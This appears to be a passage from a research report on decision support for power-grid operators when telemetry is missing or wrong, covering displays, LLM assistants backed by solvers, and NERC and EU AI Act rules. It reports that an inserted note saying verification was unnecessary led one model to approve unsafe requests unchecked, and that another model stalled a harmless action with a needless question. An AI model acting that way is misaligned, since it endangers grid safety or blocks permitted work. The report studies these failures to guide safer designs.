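The results are good evidence that operators can navigate the tool. They are much weaker evidence on whether it leads to better decisions, because nobody did the same tasks without it. The workload score of zero comes from three people, two of whom the researchers chose because they had done very well in the first round, and it may be zero mainly because the tasks were easy. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation could have led to other results. Two of the five researchers, Viebahn and Ayedh, work at TenneT, and Viebahn helped develop the tool.

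More importantly for degraded data, the test included no case in which the tool's plans were poor, so an operator who always chose the plan with the fewest red cells would have done well. The test therefore doesn't show whether the display would help operators notice that the tool was using a wrong forecast or an outdated switch position.

In the recordings, the operators usually followed the same 20 steps, but they sometimes skipped the last two, opening the substation drawing and checking the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This is a sensible way to save time when the plan is familiar and the data are good. But an operator who skipped the drawing would not see that a breaker's position was unknown, so the warning would have to appear earlier, next to the plan in the main table.

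### A power plant missing from the forecast

A wrong forecast caused such a problem while Koster (2025) was observing TenneT's control room for the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*. An operator saw a line's loading rise to 110%, although the forecast showed no congestion there. When it reached 120%, he tested two switching actions in the EMS, but neither was enough. Paying producers to change their output would have taken too long. He therefore isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left the grid unable to withstand a further failure. He then arranged a slower, lasting solution with two producers.

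While waiting for it to take effect, he looked for the cause. A plant that had declared an output of 0 megawatts was producing 70. TenneT's systems held both numbers, but no system had alerted him to the difference. GridOptions uses the same forecasts, so it could not have prepared a plan for this overload the evening before.

Comparing each plant's measured output with its forecast could have given an earlier warning. The assistant could list the plants where the two differ and mark every plan that depends on a wrong forecast. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues recognise that forecast data are usually flawed and propose rechecking the plans against real-time data from the EMS. The display should then show the operator the results for both sets of data, because a plan that works only with the forecast is no longer safe to use.

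### A message for a substation without telemetry

When data are missing, an operator needs to know which part of the grid is affected, how old the last readings are, which conclusions still hold, how far the flows could differ from the estimate and how long the decision can wait. One message can cover all of this, as an example on the three-bus grid shows. As before, substation 2 stops reporting at 17:20, and a storm will reach line 1–3 at 18:00. One unit is now 100 megawatts, so each line can carry 140 megawatts. The example also assumes a 10% chance that the load at substation 2 is above 40 megawatts.

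| Part of the message | **Illustration: message at 17:25** |
|---|---|
| Affected area | Substation 2. No readings or breaker positions since 17:20. |
| Still valid | Line 1–3 carries 80 MW (measured at 17:25). Lines 1–2 and 2–3 appear to be closed and carry an estimated 45–65 and 15–35 MW. No line is overloaded now. |
| In doubt | If line 1–3 fails, line 1–2 would carry about 130 MW (range 125–145, limit 140). Chance of exceeding the limit: about 1 in 10. |
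| Missing fact | Load at substation 2. Forecast: 20 MW (range 10–50). The grid is secure if the load is 40 MW or less. |
| If you wait | The storm arrives at 18:00 and the reserve unit needs 20 minutes to start. Decide by 17:40. After that, only cutting consumption would work in time. |
| Options | Phone substation 2 for its load and the flow on line 1–2. Or start the reserve unit with 5 MW, which lowers the worst case to 140 MW but is probably unnecessary. |

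An assistant could instead use the same calculation to display "Grid secure, confidence 90%". The operator would not learn that the remaining 10% comes from one substation that is not sending data, that a phone call could settle the question, or that only 15 minutes are left. The same 90% might appear on a day when every meter works and the doubt comes from the weather forecast, which a phone call would not resolve. The percentage also leaves out how bad the outcome could be. Here the worst case is 5 megawatts, or less than 4%, above the limit, and a 10% chance of that is far less serious than a 10% chance of losing a whole region.

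The probability is still worth including, because a range of 125 to 145 alone might suggest that an overload is about as likely as not, when the chance is only 1 in 10. But like any stated confidence, the probability has to be based on cases with similar gaps in the data.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues call a limit like the 17:40 one the "last time to decide". Each option has its own limit, so a screen could list the options in the order they expire. The assistant should also keep the message up to date. At 17:35 the last readings from substation 2 would be 15 minutes old and the range might be wider. If the substation had recovered by then, the assistant should state that the warning no longer applies.

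A table of plans needs the same information. Suppose that the silent substation is one of the three that plan C reconfigures. The loadings might then look like this:

| Plan | Estimate | Range with the missing data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 95–102% |
| B | 90% | 87–94% |
| C | 87% | 80–103% |

Plan C still has the lowest estimate, but only plan B stays below 100% across its whole range. Under plan C, the operator also could not see whether the switches had moved at the substation that is not sending data. The program has to calculate the range separately for each plan, because a missing value can affect one plan greatly and another hardly at all.

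Koster's thesis proposes a way to show how uncertainty changes over time. In a mock-up based on GridOptions, the operator moves along a timeline to see how the forecast has changed and how well each plan would have worked under each version. A plan that would have worked under six successive forecasts deserves more confidence than one that works only under the latest. Two experts reviewed the mock-up in one-hour sessions and considered it feasible and useful, but no operators tried it. One of the experts compared it to watching clouds move on a rain radar.

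### What experiments found about showing confidence

The TenneT study did not vary how the tool showed uncertainty, so the evidence on this comes from other kinds of work. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) summarise in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, pilots used an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Some saw how confident the aid was in each case, while others knew only how reliable it was overall. Those who saw the confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. But many of them did the opposite of what the aid advised whenever its confidence was low, even though the advice was sometimes right.

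Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested confidence ratings and explanations in one experiment. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Every student did half the missions with a brief display and half with a fuller one, which showed how the program had reached its recommendation and how conditions would affect both vehicles.

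With the fuller display, students told good advice from bad more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. The confidence labels made no overall difference. When confidence was low, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, took longer and found the task harder.

A low-confidence label brings no clear gain by itself. In an invented example, 60 of 100 low-confidence recommendations are right and 40 are wrong. If the label leads an operator to reject an extra fifth of them without checking which are wrong, the operator avoids 8 mistakes but loses 12 good recommendations. This might still be worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one. But to reject mainly the wrong ones, the operator needs a fact to check, such as the load at substation 2.

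Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, obtained a similar result with students who steered a simulated ship away from collisions. Their aid gave the right direction in 28 of the 32 cases that required a turn. In one experiment, the researchers explained to 72 students beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. These students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier study, in which the aid did not consider those rules. In a second experiment, adding confidence ratings to the advice brought no benefit. The first comparison is weaker than the second because it uses separate studies and the aid itself had changed.

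Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that Bartlett and McCarley expressed an aid's certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1 and as a percentage, and that none of these formats improved people's use of the aid. Alarms with several levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", have done better than alarms with only two. Graded alarms may help because people can see how urgently they need to look at something, whereas people given advice with a percentage must still work out what to do about the remaining doubt.

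These findings favour the longer message over the bare percentage, but the experiments didn't test it directly. Students with a few hours' practice may use confidence estimates differently from operators who have seen hundreds of forecasts fail. The aids' errors also occurred in ordinary conditions, with no sensors missing. TenneT could test this in its training simulator by hiding a substation's readings and giving operators the percentage in some cases and the full message in others. The most useful measures would be how often operators chose a safe action, how often they acted unnecessarily and how long they took.

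### When people stop checking

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that showing more of a program's reasoning usually helps people use its advice correctly but can also make them more inclined to agree with it. This tendency to follow a program's output without enough checking is called automation bias. A detailed message with precise numbers may look well founded even when it rests on a wrong meter reading. The sample message therefore separates measured values from estimates and suggests a second reading to check the first.

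Automation can also make people think less about the problem themselves. In Kornowicz's experiment, participants without help mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics when they explained their decisions. Those with any form of AI help, including the evaluative group, averaged between 1.6 and 2.0. They may have left part of the thinking to the program, though some of the difference could arise because they also had the program to write about.

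Over time, operators may lose track of what the system is doing and struggle to take over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* gives the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as examples. Trust in a familiar display can have a similar effect, as when FirstEnergy's operators discounted outside warnings in 2003.

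Koster found that TenneT's operators constantly form theories about what is happening and check them against several systems. If a forecast predicts congestion, for example, they may look at electricity prices to judge whether producers will reduce their output anyway. An assistant that did all of this for them could save time but would leave them with less practice. Letting operators enter their own plans, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest, would keep them practising. If there is time during a data failure, the assistant could also ask the operator to estimate the missing load before showing its own estimate.

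### Too much to read

An obvious objection to the sample message is its length. An attention budget limits how many messages reach operators, but not how long each one takes to read. TenneT's operators already have six screens each and a shared video wall to watch. Koster observed that during congestion they concentrate entirely on the immediate problem and sometimes watch only the bar charts of line loadings. Extra information about longer-term issues then hinders them. Evaluative AI also takes more mental effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

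The experiments suggest that the amount of information matters less than how useful it is. Kornowicz's participants took 11 to 16 seconds longer when they had evidence, but gained nothing from it. In the vehicle experiment, the fuller display made decisions faster, probably because it gave students results they would otherwise have had to work out. Similarly, an operator who sees "decide by 17:40" does not have to look up when the storm will arrive and subtract the time the reserve unit needs to start.

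Koster proposes "folding" information: showing a short summary and letting the operator open the details. The sample message could fold into two lines: "Substation 2 silent since 17:20. Grid may not survive loss of line 1–3; phone for load or decide on reserve by 17:40." On the evening before, when operators have time to compare plans, the details could be open from the start. In an emergency, operators may read only the summary, so it must include the deadline and the uncertainty.

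Folding shortens each message but does not help an operator who has ten messages spread across six screens. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues warn that adding more separate tools can overload operators and make them less aware of the grid's condition. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose "hypervision", a single interface that combines key information with live events and helps operators decide which tasks come first. It is meant to let operators spend less effort monitoring alarms and more on the tasks themselves. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues add that reducing the number of screens should not leave operators with less insight or control.

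Such an interface could rank the operator's tasks, but when data are degraded, the ranking helps only if the program treats missing information as a possible danger. Suppose the list contains a line that will reach 97% of its limit at 20:00 and the silent substation, where a failure would load line 1–2 to an estimated 93%. Ranking by estimated loading puts the substation second. But it should come first, because the loading on line 1–2 could be as high as 104% and the operator has to decide by 17:40.

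A single interface could also hide disagreements between its sources. The operator in Koster's example found the undeclared 70 megawatts by comparing a forecast with live measurements from another system. If the interface had merged them into one "best estimate" of, say, 35 megawatts, he would have seen a wrong number and no sign of the conflict. An integrated display should therefore compare its sources automatically and show both values when they differ enough to change which plan the operator would choose.

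## Language-model assistants that rely on grid simulators

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can turn an operator's question into a grid study and explain the result in plain words. It can also invent plausible figures. Developers therefore leave the arithmetic to a solver, a conventional program that calculates flows and voltages from a model of the grid. This protects operators from invented results, but the solver uses whatever data it receives, even an outdated breaker position.

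### One request through two systems

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory. An operator might ask what would happen if the line between buses 37 and 40 went out of service, an example from *GridMind*.

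| Stage | eGridGPT | GridMind |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | The model reads the question together with live data from SCADA, the state estimator and contingency analysis | The model identifies the grid and the line, and looks in its memory for a solved starting case |
| Calculate | The model drafts suggestions, and a simulated copy of the grid tests them | The model calls a solver with the line removed |
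| Check | Filters discard suggestions that would harm the grid | Software checks that the solver settled on an answer and that the power balance is almost exact |
| Explain | The operator sees the remaining options and decides | The model compares costs, voltages and line loadings, taking each figure from stored solver output |

eGridGPT's design also lets the operator add "what if" cases before the final filter, such as a failure of communication equipment that interrupts the data. Such a case would show how well a plan would work if data were lost later, but it would not detect data that are already missing.

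Choi and colleagues report only one result, which concerns matching equipment names rather than operating advice. Grid companies often use different names for the same equipment in their control-room and planning models, and staff need weeks to match them. A small language model matched them within a minute. The flows in the resulting planning model closely matched those in the state estimator's version, but this comparison could not reveal an error in the state estimate, because the error would have appeared in both.

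### GridMind's tests

Jin and colleagues ran GridMind with six language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on standard test grids with 14 to 300 buses. In every run on the 118-bus grid, all six models found the cheapest generator settings that respect the limits.

The models also had to name the five most critical lines on that grid and give the largest overload that losing one of them would cause. Five models named the same lines and reported 137%. GPT-5 Mini named four of those lines and a different fifth, and reported 165%. If both figures are correct solver results, the five models that agreed missed the worst case. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this task, although simulating the loss of every line would have provided one.

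These tests used complete grid files. Jin and colleagues announce tests of robustness to "input perturbations" but report no results. In one printed GridMind session, however, the 118-bus grid had a load of 4,242 megawatts and a reported generation of only 3,868, when generation should slightly exceed load to cover losses. GridMind pointed out the gap of 374 megawatts and advised the user to check the data. It still simulated 186 outages, reported that none caused an overload, and recommended equipment to support the voltage.

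The gap may be harmless, because the paper lists 54 generators for this grid while the session's count is 53, so the total may leave out the generator that balances the system. The line loadings are stranger, with a maximum of about 4% in the session's detailed outage checks against 137% in the main test, perhaps because the grid file contained placeholder limits instead of real ones. Argonne National Laboratory's feature article *GridMind* quotes Kim as saying that all results come from tested tools and that the system verifies them before the user sees them. The figures in this session came from such tools but were still inconsistent. GridMind was right to give a warning, but it should have withheld its conclusions about overloads until someone had checked the balance and the limits.

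### What a solver check can establish

Software can compare each figure in an answer with the solver's output, which exposes invented numbers. It can also simulate a proposed action and reject it if it breaks a physical limit. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, tested such checks on a simulated rural network where three programs forecast loads, estimated voltages, and controlled batteries and renewable output. In the worst case, a unit or scaling error by the control program pushed the highest voltage to 1.067 times its nominal value, above the limit of 1.05. With the checks, the peak was 1.043. However, the checks missed most messages that were out of date but consistent with each other.

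A solver check cannot show whether the grid model matches the real grid. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a program that simulates a language model's commands before releasing them. The paper states that the program's guarantee against unsafe commands holds only "under twin and measurement fidelity", meaning that the simulated grid and the readings are accurate.

The three-bus grid shows what can go wrong. Bus 1 produces 130 megawatts, bus 2 consumes 20, and bus 3 draws 110 from the grid. Each line can carry 140 megawatts. Line 2–3 has just opened, but its breaker status is stale, so the model still shows the line as closed. The operator asks whether a power station at bus 3 can shut down for repairs while bus 1 produces 60 megawatts more.

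| Line | Now, in the model | Now, in reality | After the plan, in the model | After the plan, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| 2–3 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 80 | 110 | 120 | 170 |

The solver converges, the power balance is exact and no line in the model exceeds 86% of its limit. A language model could report all this accurately and still recommend the plan, which would load the actual line 1–3 to 121% of its limit. The meter on that line reads 110 megawatts, while the model has 80, so checking the meter would have exposed the error. The assistant should therefore compare the solver's starting case with live readings before it simulates anything, much as a state estimator's residual test does.

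Contingency analysis would also have ruled out this plan, because it simulates the loss of line 2–3, which is already open in reality. In general, a plan that survives the loss of any one line in the model can tolerate one line that is open but modeled as closed, although this uses up the safety margin. Even without the plan, the grid can survive losing line 1–3 in the model, but in reality this would cut off bus 3.

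### Solver checks with wrong records

How often such errors go undetected depends on the kind of error. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local network with 26 solar plants and requests to let some of them feed in more power, which raises the voltage. Xia deliberately placed the requests close to the voltage limit and put errors into the records the solver used. The table gives the share of unsafe requests that each check approved.

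| Error in the records | Solver check alone | With bad-data tests | With independent readings and a trial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong switch positions | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Solar plant listed on the wrong phase | 43% | 42% | 12% |
| Line impedance recorded too low | 24% | 24% | 10% |
| Transformer setting one step too low | 19% | 14% | 1% |
| Solar plant's voltage control off, but recorded as on | 12% | 12% | 3% |

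Bad-data tests detected the wrong switch positions, but they also rejected every safe request until someone corrected the records. This is close to abstention, and it is the right response if the operator learns which record to check. Local networks have three sets of wires, called phases, and a small solar plant may connect to only one. The tests hardly helped with a wrong phase, because the estimator adjusted its estimates to fit part of the inconsistency and the rest was usually too small to detect.

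The last column adds voltage readings from four smart meters, which the original estimate did not use. The software adds the predicted rise to each measured voltage, then carries out a quarter or half of the request and checks whether the voltage responds as predicted. This trial step tests the model itself, but it is also a real action on the grid. The stricter check rejected 22% of safe requests when the records were correct, compared with 2% for the solver alone. All the safe requests were within 1% of the limit, and Xia expects far fewer rejections elsewhere. Meter readings also take minutes to arrive.

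Smart meters are not fully independent of the solver's model, because a meter's recorded phase comes from the same database. One wrong entry can cause errors in both. An assistant that asks for a second reading should look for one that depends on different records.

### Language models with incomplete or wrong information

Most evaluations give the model correct data. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden program to recompute an assistant's results, but according to Xia it never corrupts the assistant's inputs.

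Xia also put three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in charge of the solar requests. They could run the estimator and solver, read smart meters, carry out a trial step, and approve, reduce, reject or escalate a request. With a solar plant on the wrong phase, a simple program that relied on the estimate caused a voltage violation in 13 of 23 unsafe requests. Haiku caused four, Sonnet one and Opus none. Across all the tests without an external check, the models read the meters in 89 to 100% of cases without being told to.

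They had good conditions for this because each tool labelled its output with its source and independent readings were available. They were also cautious, releasing only 68 to 76% of the power sought in the safe requests when the records were correct.

Written instructions did not reliably improve on this. When Xia added rules for checking to the prompt, the number of violations changed to one for Haiku, four for Sonnet and two for Opus, differences that could be due to chance. In another test, with falsified solar readings, a note saying that no verification was necessary led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. An external check that the models could not skip reduced the violations caused by wrong phases to one in 69 unsafe requests. But when Haiku and Sonnet could call that check themselves, they nearly always did, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations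 further. The check itself had missed almost all the remaining violations.

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested smaller open models on the different task of restoring power after a fault on a local network. The models received SCADA readings, customer calls and fault indicators, and could send a simulated crew to inspect a location, which took 45 minutes. The score is the avoidable cost of the outage, from 0 for the best plan found to 1 for a result no better than doing nothing.

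| Model | Complete, correct reports | Gaps and errors, data marked 10 minutes old | Same, marked 45 minutes old | Most gaps and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.065 | 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.158 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.102 | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.172 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.060 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.140 |

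Every language model did worse when the data had gaps and errors. The averages don't show how much results varied between runs. At least half of each model's runs matched the best plan, but its worst 5% scored 0.81 or more (lower is better). With gaps and errors in the data, an idealised conventional restoration program scored 0.054, better than any of the language models.

The two middle columns differ only in the age label, since the simulator supplied current readings in both. The scores hardly changed, and a model could ignore the label without scoring worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these models can handle old readings. A safety check also blocked 15,706 actions, 96% of which would have caused a physical violation. That check used the true state of the simulated grid, and no control room has the true state of a real one.

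Outside power engineering, *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines whether language models detect when an instruction lacks essential information. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email even though the instruction no longer named the sender and several emails could have matched. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 delayed a harmless action by asking an unnecessary question. Newer models may do better, but a grid company should test for both errors.

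### Safeguards between the data and the answer

The model needs the age, source and quality flag of each reading as well as its value. GridMind records when the solver ran, and eGridGPT's design records when a suggestion appeared and whether it came from the software or the operator, but neither paper describes a record of how old the measurements were. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) explains that the computer that collects PMU data may fill a gap with a placeholder and flag it only in a status field, which other software can drop when it passes on the number. The paper adds that such flags do not identify all bad data.

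If the solver fails to converge, the assistant should give no recommendation from that study. GridMind's automatic recovery can try a different algorithm, which is reasonable because the equations stay the same. Loosening the tolerance is riskier because it may produce an answer from a wrong model. In 2003, MISO's estimator failed to solve because a line status was wrong, and the failure was a useful clue to the error. *RestoreBench* (2026) tests whether language models can take corrective actions that make 46 non-converging cases of the 118-bus grid solvable. This skill is valuable in planning studies, but in a control room, an assistant that adjusts loads until the solver converges could hide a wrong line status. It should first report the failure and ask the operator to confirm the positions of doubtful switches.

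GridMind's instructions forbid the language model to make up solver outputs, but the model should also be prevented from making up inputs. Its tools let it change the load at a bus and run the solver again. If the load at bus 2 is missing and the model enters 20 megawatts because that seems typical, every figure in the answer will come from a real calculation that used a guess. The software should accept only values from the control room's data systems, a named forecast or the operator, and label any substitute for a missing value as an estimate.

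A log of assumptions lets the operator find these substitutes. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) describes an assistant that reads selected lines of the solver's results file, so that each reported value traces back to a particular line of that file. A grid assistant could record its inputs in the same way, for example "line 2–3 assumed closed, last confirmed at 17:20". It could then repeat the study with line 2–3 open, and in the example above it would find the overload. With three doubtful switches, the assistant could test all eight combinations, but ten switches give 1,024, so it would have to concentrate on those near the lines that its plan affects.

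Ordinary software should enforce these rules, because a language model might not follow its instructions. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. The model can use only approved tools, and any action with side effects needs the operator's approval. In 590 runs, the model completed 93.7% of its tasks, and the rules held in every run. A rule against using expired readings could work the same way.

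### What utilities use and what laboratories have demonstrated

The clearest example of daily use is at CAISO, which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Its staff review more than 700 new requests a day to take power stations or lines out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a language-model system called Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anomalies for the reviewers, who make the decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built Genie, and gives no figures for missed errors or false alarms.

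Genie's main job is to find poor data before they reach the control room. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan warn in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, an account of the earlier pilot, that inaccurate or incomplete requests can cause problems in real-time operation. For example, a wrong date could leave a line in service in the next day's model when it is actually out. Checking requests the night before gives staff time to phone the owner, and a false alarm does little harm. Genie's success at this task is weak evidence of how a language model would perform during an overload with missing readings.

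Other uses are further from operating decisions or at an earlier stage. National Grid has built GridGPT for its employees. Utility Analytics Week's *Building a Utility-Native AI Platform with National Grid's GridGPT* (2026) lists data analysis, document summaries and operational research among the assistant's tasks. In Germany, the Fraunhofer research organisation has begun testing an assistant called GridCompanion in working grid environments. According to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026), GridCompanion runs on the grid company's own computers and can read data from existing systems but cannot change anything.

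The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, offers a public demonstration of an assistant that answers questions about alarms. Slides from EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) state that separating operational data from the language model and using built-in guardrails eliminates hallucinations (invented answers). Even if that is true, the assistant could still faithfully summarize an alarm list that stopped updating an hour ago, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

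The laboratory behind eGridGPT has since developed an alarm dashboard. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents the dashboard and lists obstacles to control-room use, including a lack of training data and rare situations that the AI has never encountered. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by Choi's colleague Kroposki, contains a sample dialogue for this tool. The assistant reports that lines at many substations are down and no measurements are arriving, and offers to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and offers to run the power flow again. Restarting the link first is sensible. But without new measurements, the overloads must come from old readings or a calculation, and the assistant does not tell the operator which.

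## What rules require when input data are poor

Grid companies in North America must follow NERC standards on poor data, which were written for conventional control-room software. The European Union's AI Act may cover grid assistants from December 2027, and security agencies in several countries have published voluntary advice. These texts give companies plenty of guidance on what operators must see and do when readings fail, but no numerical threshold for when an assistant should stop giving advice.

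### Showing operators that the data are poor

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010) applies to transmission operators and to balancing authorities, which keep production and consumption equal. *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (IRO-018) sets nearly the same duties for reliability coordinators such as MISO. NERC listed the report on the 2003 blackout among those it considered for the two standards.

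The current versions are TOP-010-1(i) and IRO-018-1(i), where the "(i)" marks a change in risk ratings. FERC had NERC raise the rating of IRO-018's data-quality duty from medium to high, while the analysis duty stayed at medium. A March notice from FERC (2026) still lists IRO-018-1(i) among the standards, and Coyne's (2026) schedule of upcoming standards in *Standards Update* contains no replacement for either.

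The table lists a transmission operator's duties. The examples come from two NERC documents, *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) and *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), which explain the requirements but don't add to them.

| Subject | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Set criteria for their quality | Value out of range, not updated in time, or typed in by hand |
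| Readings | Show their quality to operators | Colour codes, quality flags |
| Readings | Act with the supplier of the data when poor data affect an assessment | Call the supplier, change the source, enter values by hand |
| State estimator and contingency analysis | Set quality criteria, show the quality to staff and deal with problems | Large mismatches, no convergence, too long since the last solution |
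| Alarm program | Monitor it and notify operators if it fails | A "heartbeat" or "watchdog" program |

The company chooses its own criteria for flagging poor data. One control room could flag a reading as stale after one minute and another after twenty, and both would have a criterion. NERC grades a breach by how many required parts are missing from the company's procedure, not by how well the criteria work.

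Operators must see the quality of the readings, but NERC explains that a company may show the quality of its analysis only to support engineers. This is a weak point, because warnings about a malfunctioning state estimator could still reach the engineers and not the operators. Something similar happened in 2003, when FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that servers were failing and did not tell the operators.

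The 2019 guidance also suggests combining several measures of software health into one index, with warnings when it moves two or three standard deviations from normal. But an index for a whole grid can hide a local failure. If a region that supplies 5% of readings stops reporting, average data availability falls only from 100% to 95%, even though an assistant would have no current data from that region. The guidance recommends monitoring several criteria, and an assistant would need to monitor them separately for each area.

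FirstEnergy had no function that reported when its alarms failed, and TOP-010 now requires one. NERC adds that the program monitoring the alarm program must keep working if the alarm program stalls. This requirement covers only the alarm program, so TOP-010 does not clearly require a message to the operator if an assistant crashes and its panel stays empty.

### An assessment every 30 minutes

NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires transmission operators to assess actual and potential conditions at least once every 30 minutes. Reliability coordinators have the same duty under IRO-008. The current versions of both standards have applied in Ontario since April 2024, according to *Standards Roadmap Milestone* (2026), a schedule from IESO, the province's grid operator.

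ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) stresses that a person makes the assessment, using the state estimator, contingency analysis and other information. The assessment is still due if the programs fail. NERC reports an average EMS outage of 77 minutes, during which at least two assessments would fall due.

Companies can then turn to a neighbour's tools, offline studies or telephone calls. NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017) also allows them to reuse an earlier contingency analysis if the grid has not changed significantly. The company must define what counts as a significant change and how long it may rely on the old result. Reuse is sensible when only the contingency program has failed and readings still arrive. After a loss of telemetry, the company cannot see whether the affected region has changed, so it would have to assume that the old result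 still applies without being able to check.

Under the same guidance, an absence of alarms may count as evidence that the state estimator was available. After the 2003 blackout, that is reasonable only if the company can show that its alarms were working. A company that loses its whole EMS has up to two hours to put its backup plan fully into effect, and it must still do an assessment every 30 minutes during the changeover.

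NERC's *Real-time Assessments* (2021) recommends that companies decide in advance how long to wait before starting their alternative procedure, for example 10 or 15 minutes. Suppose the last assessment was at 17:00, the next is due by 17:30, the tools fail at 17:05 and an assessment by hand takes 15 minutes. Staff who wait 10 minutes before starting will finish at 17:30, just in time, but if they wait 15 minutes they will finish five minutes late.

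TOP-001-6 also requires the company to notify its reliability coordinator, and any neighbours it knows are affected, of unplanned outages of telemetry, monitoring or assessment tools that last 30 minutes or more. The standard sets no deadline for giving notice once an outage reaches 30 minutes.

### Whether these duties reach an assistant

Neither TOP-010 nor IRO-018 mentions AI. Whether they apply to an assistant depends on how the company uses it. TOP-010 covers the quality of any analysis that a transmission operator uses in its real-time assessments. If operators rely on the assistant to work out what would happen after a line failure, the company should have quality criteria for the assistant's results, as it does for contingency analysis. If the assistant only proposes remedies after the operator has finished the assessment, the requirement on analysis probably does not apply. The readings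 the assistant uses would still need quality flags on the operators' screens.

The duty still applies when the assistant is only a backup, because NERC requires criteria for backup tools too. It also applies when a vendor supplies the assistant, because a company that uses someone else's analysis remains responsible for the quality of the results. The contract should therefore let the company see the age of the inputs and the state of the calculation, as well as the recommendation.

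### When the AI Act treats grid software as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main technical requirements on high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

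There is a good case that an assistant that recommends switching during an overload falls under the second part of that definition, since bad advice could contribute to a blackout or damage equipment. But one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres. A developer could argue that an assistant doesn't directly protect anything, because an operator decides whether to act on its advice.

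The Act also exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption can cover a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that matches equipment names between two databases would probably qualify. The exemption is harder to claim for an assistant meant to influence what the operator does next. Its advice still influences an operator who is free to refuse it, especially with only minutes to decide.

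A tool like GridOptions, which operators use the evening before to compare ways of avoiding congestion, falls between these cases. Its developers could present it as a planning aid that saves money, and operators have time to correct a poor plan. Yet two of its five objectives concern line loading, and operators may carry out its plans the next day. The most defensible reading is that real-time assistants for overloads are high-risk, and that whether planning tools are high-risk depends on how much the company relies on them.

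The provider makes the first judgement. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons beforehand. A grid company that builds an assistant for its own control room can be both the provider and the deployer, which is the Act's term for the organisation that uses a system.

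The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on this classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including electricity supply.

One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, a provider has to show by its own methods that an assistant is robust enough.

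### What the Act requires of a high-risk assistant

Article 13 requires the provider to give the grid company instructions that describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data. Telemetry failures are foreseeable in any control room. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time with full data and 8% of the time after losing a substation's telemetry, the operator needs both figures in the instructions.

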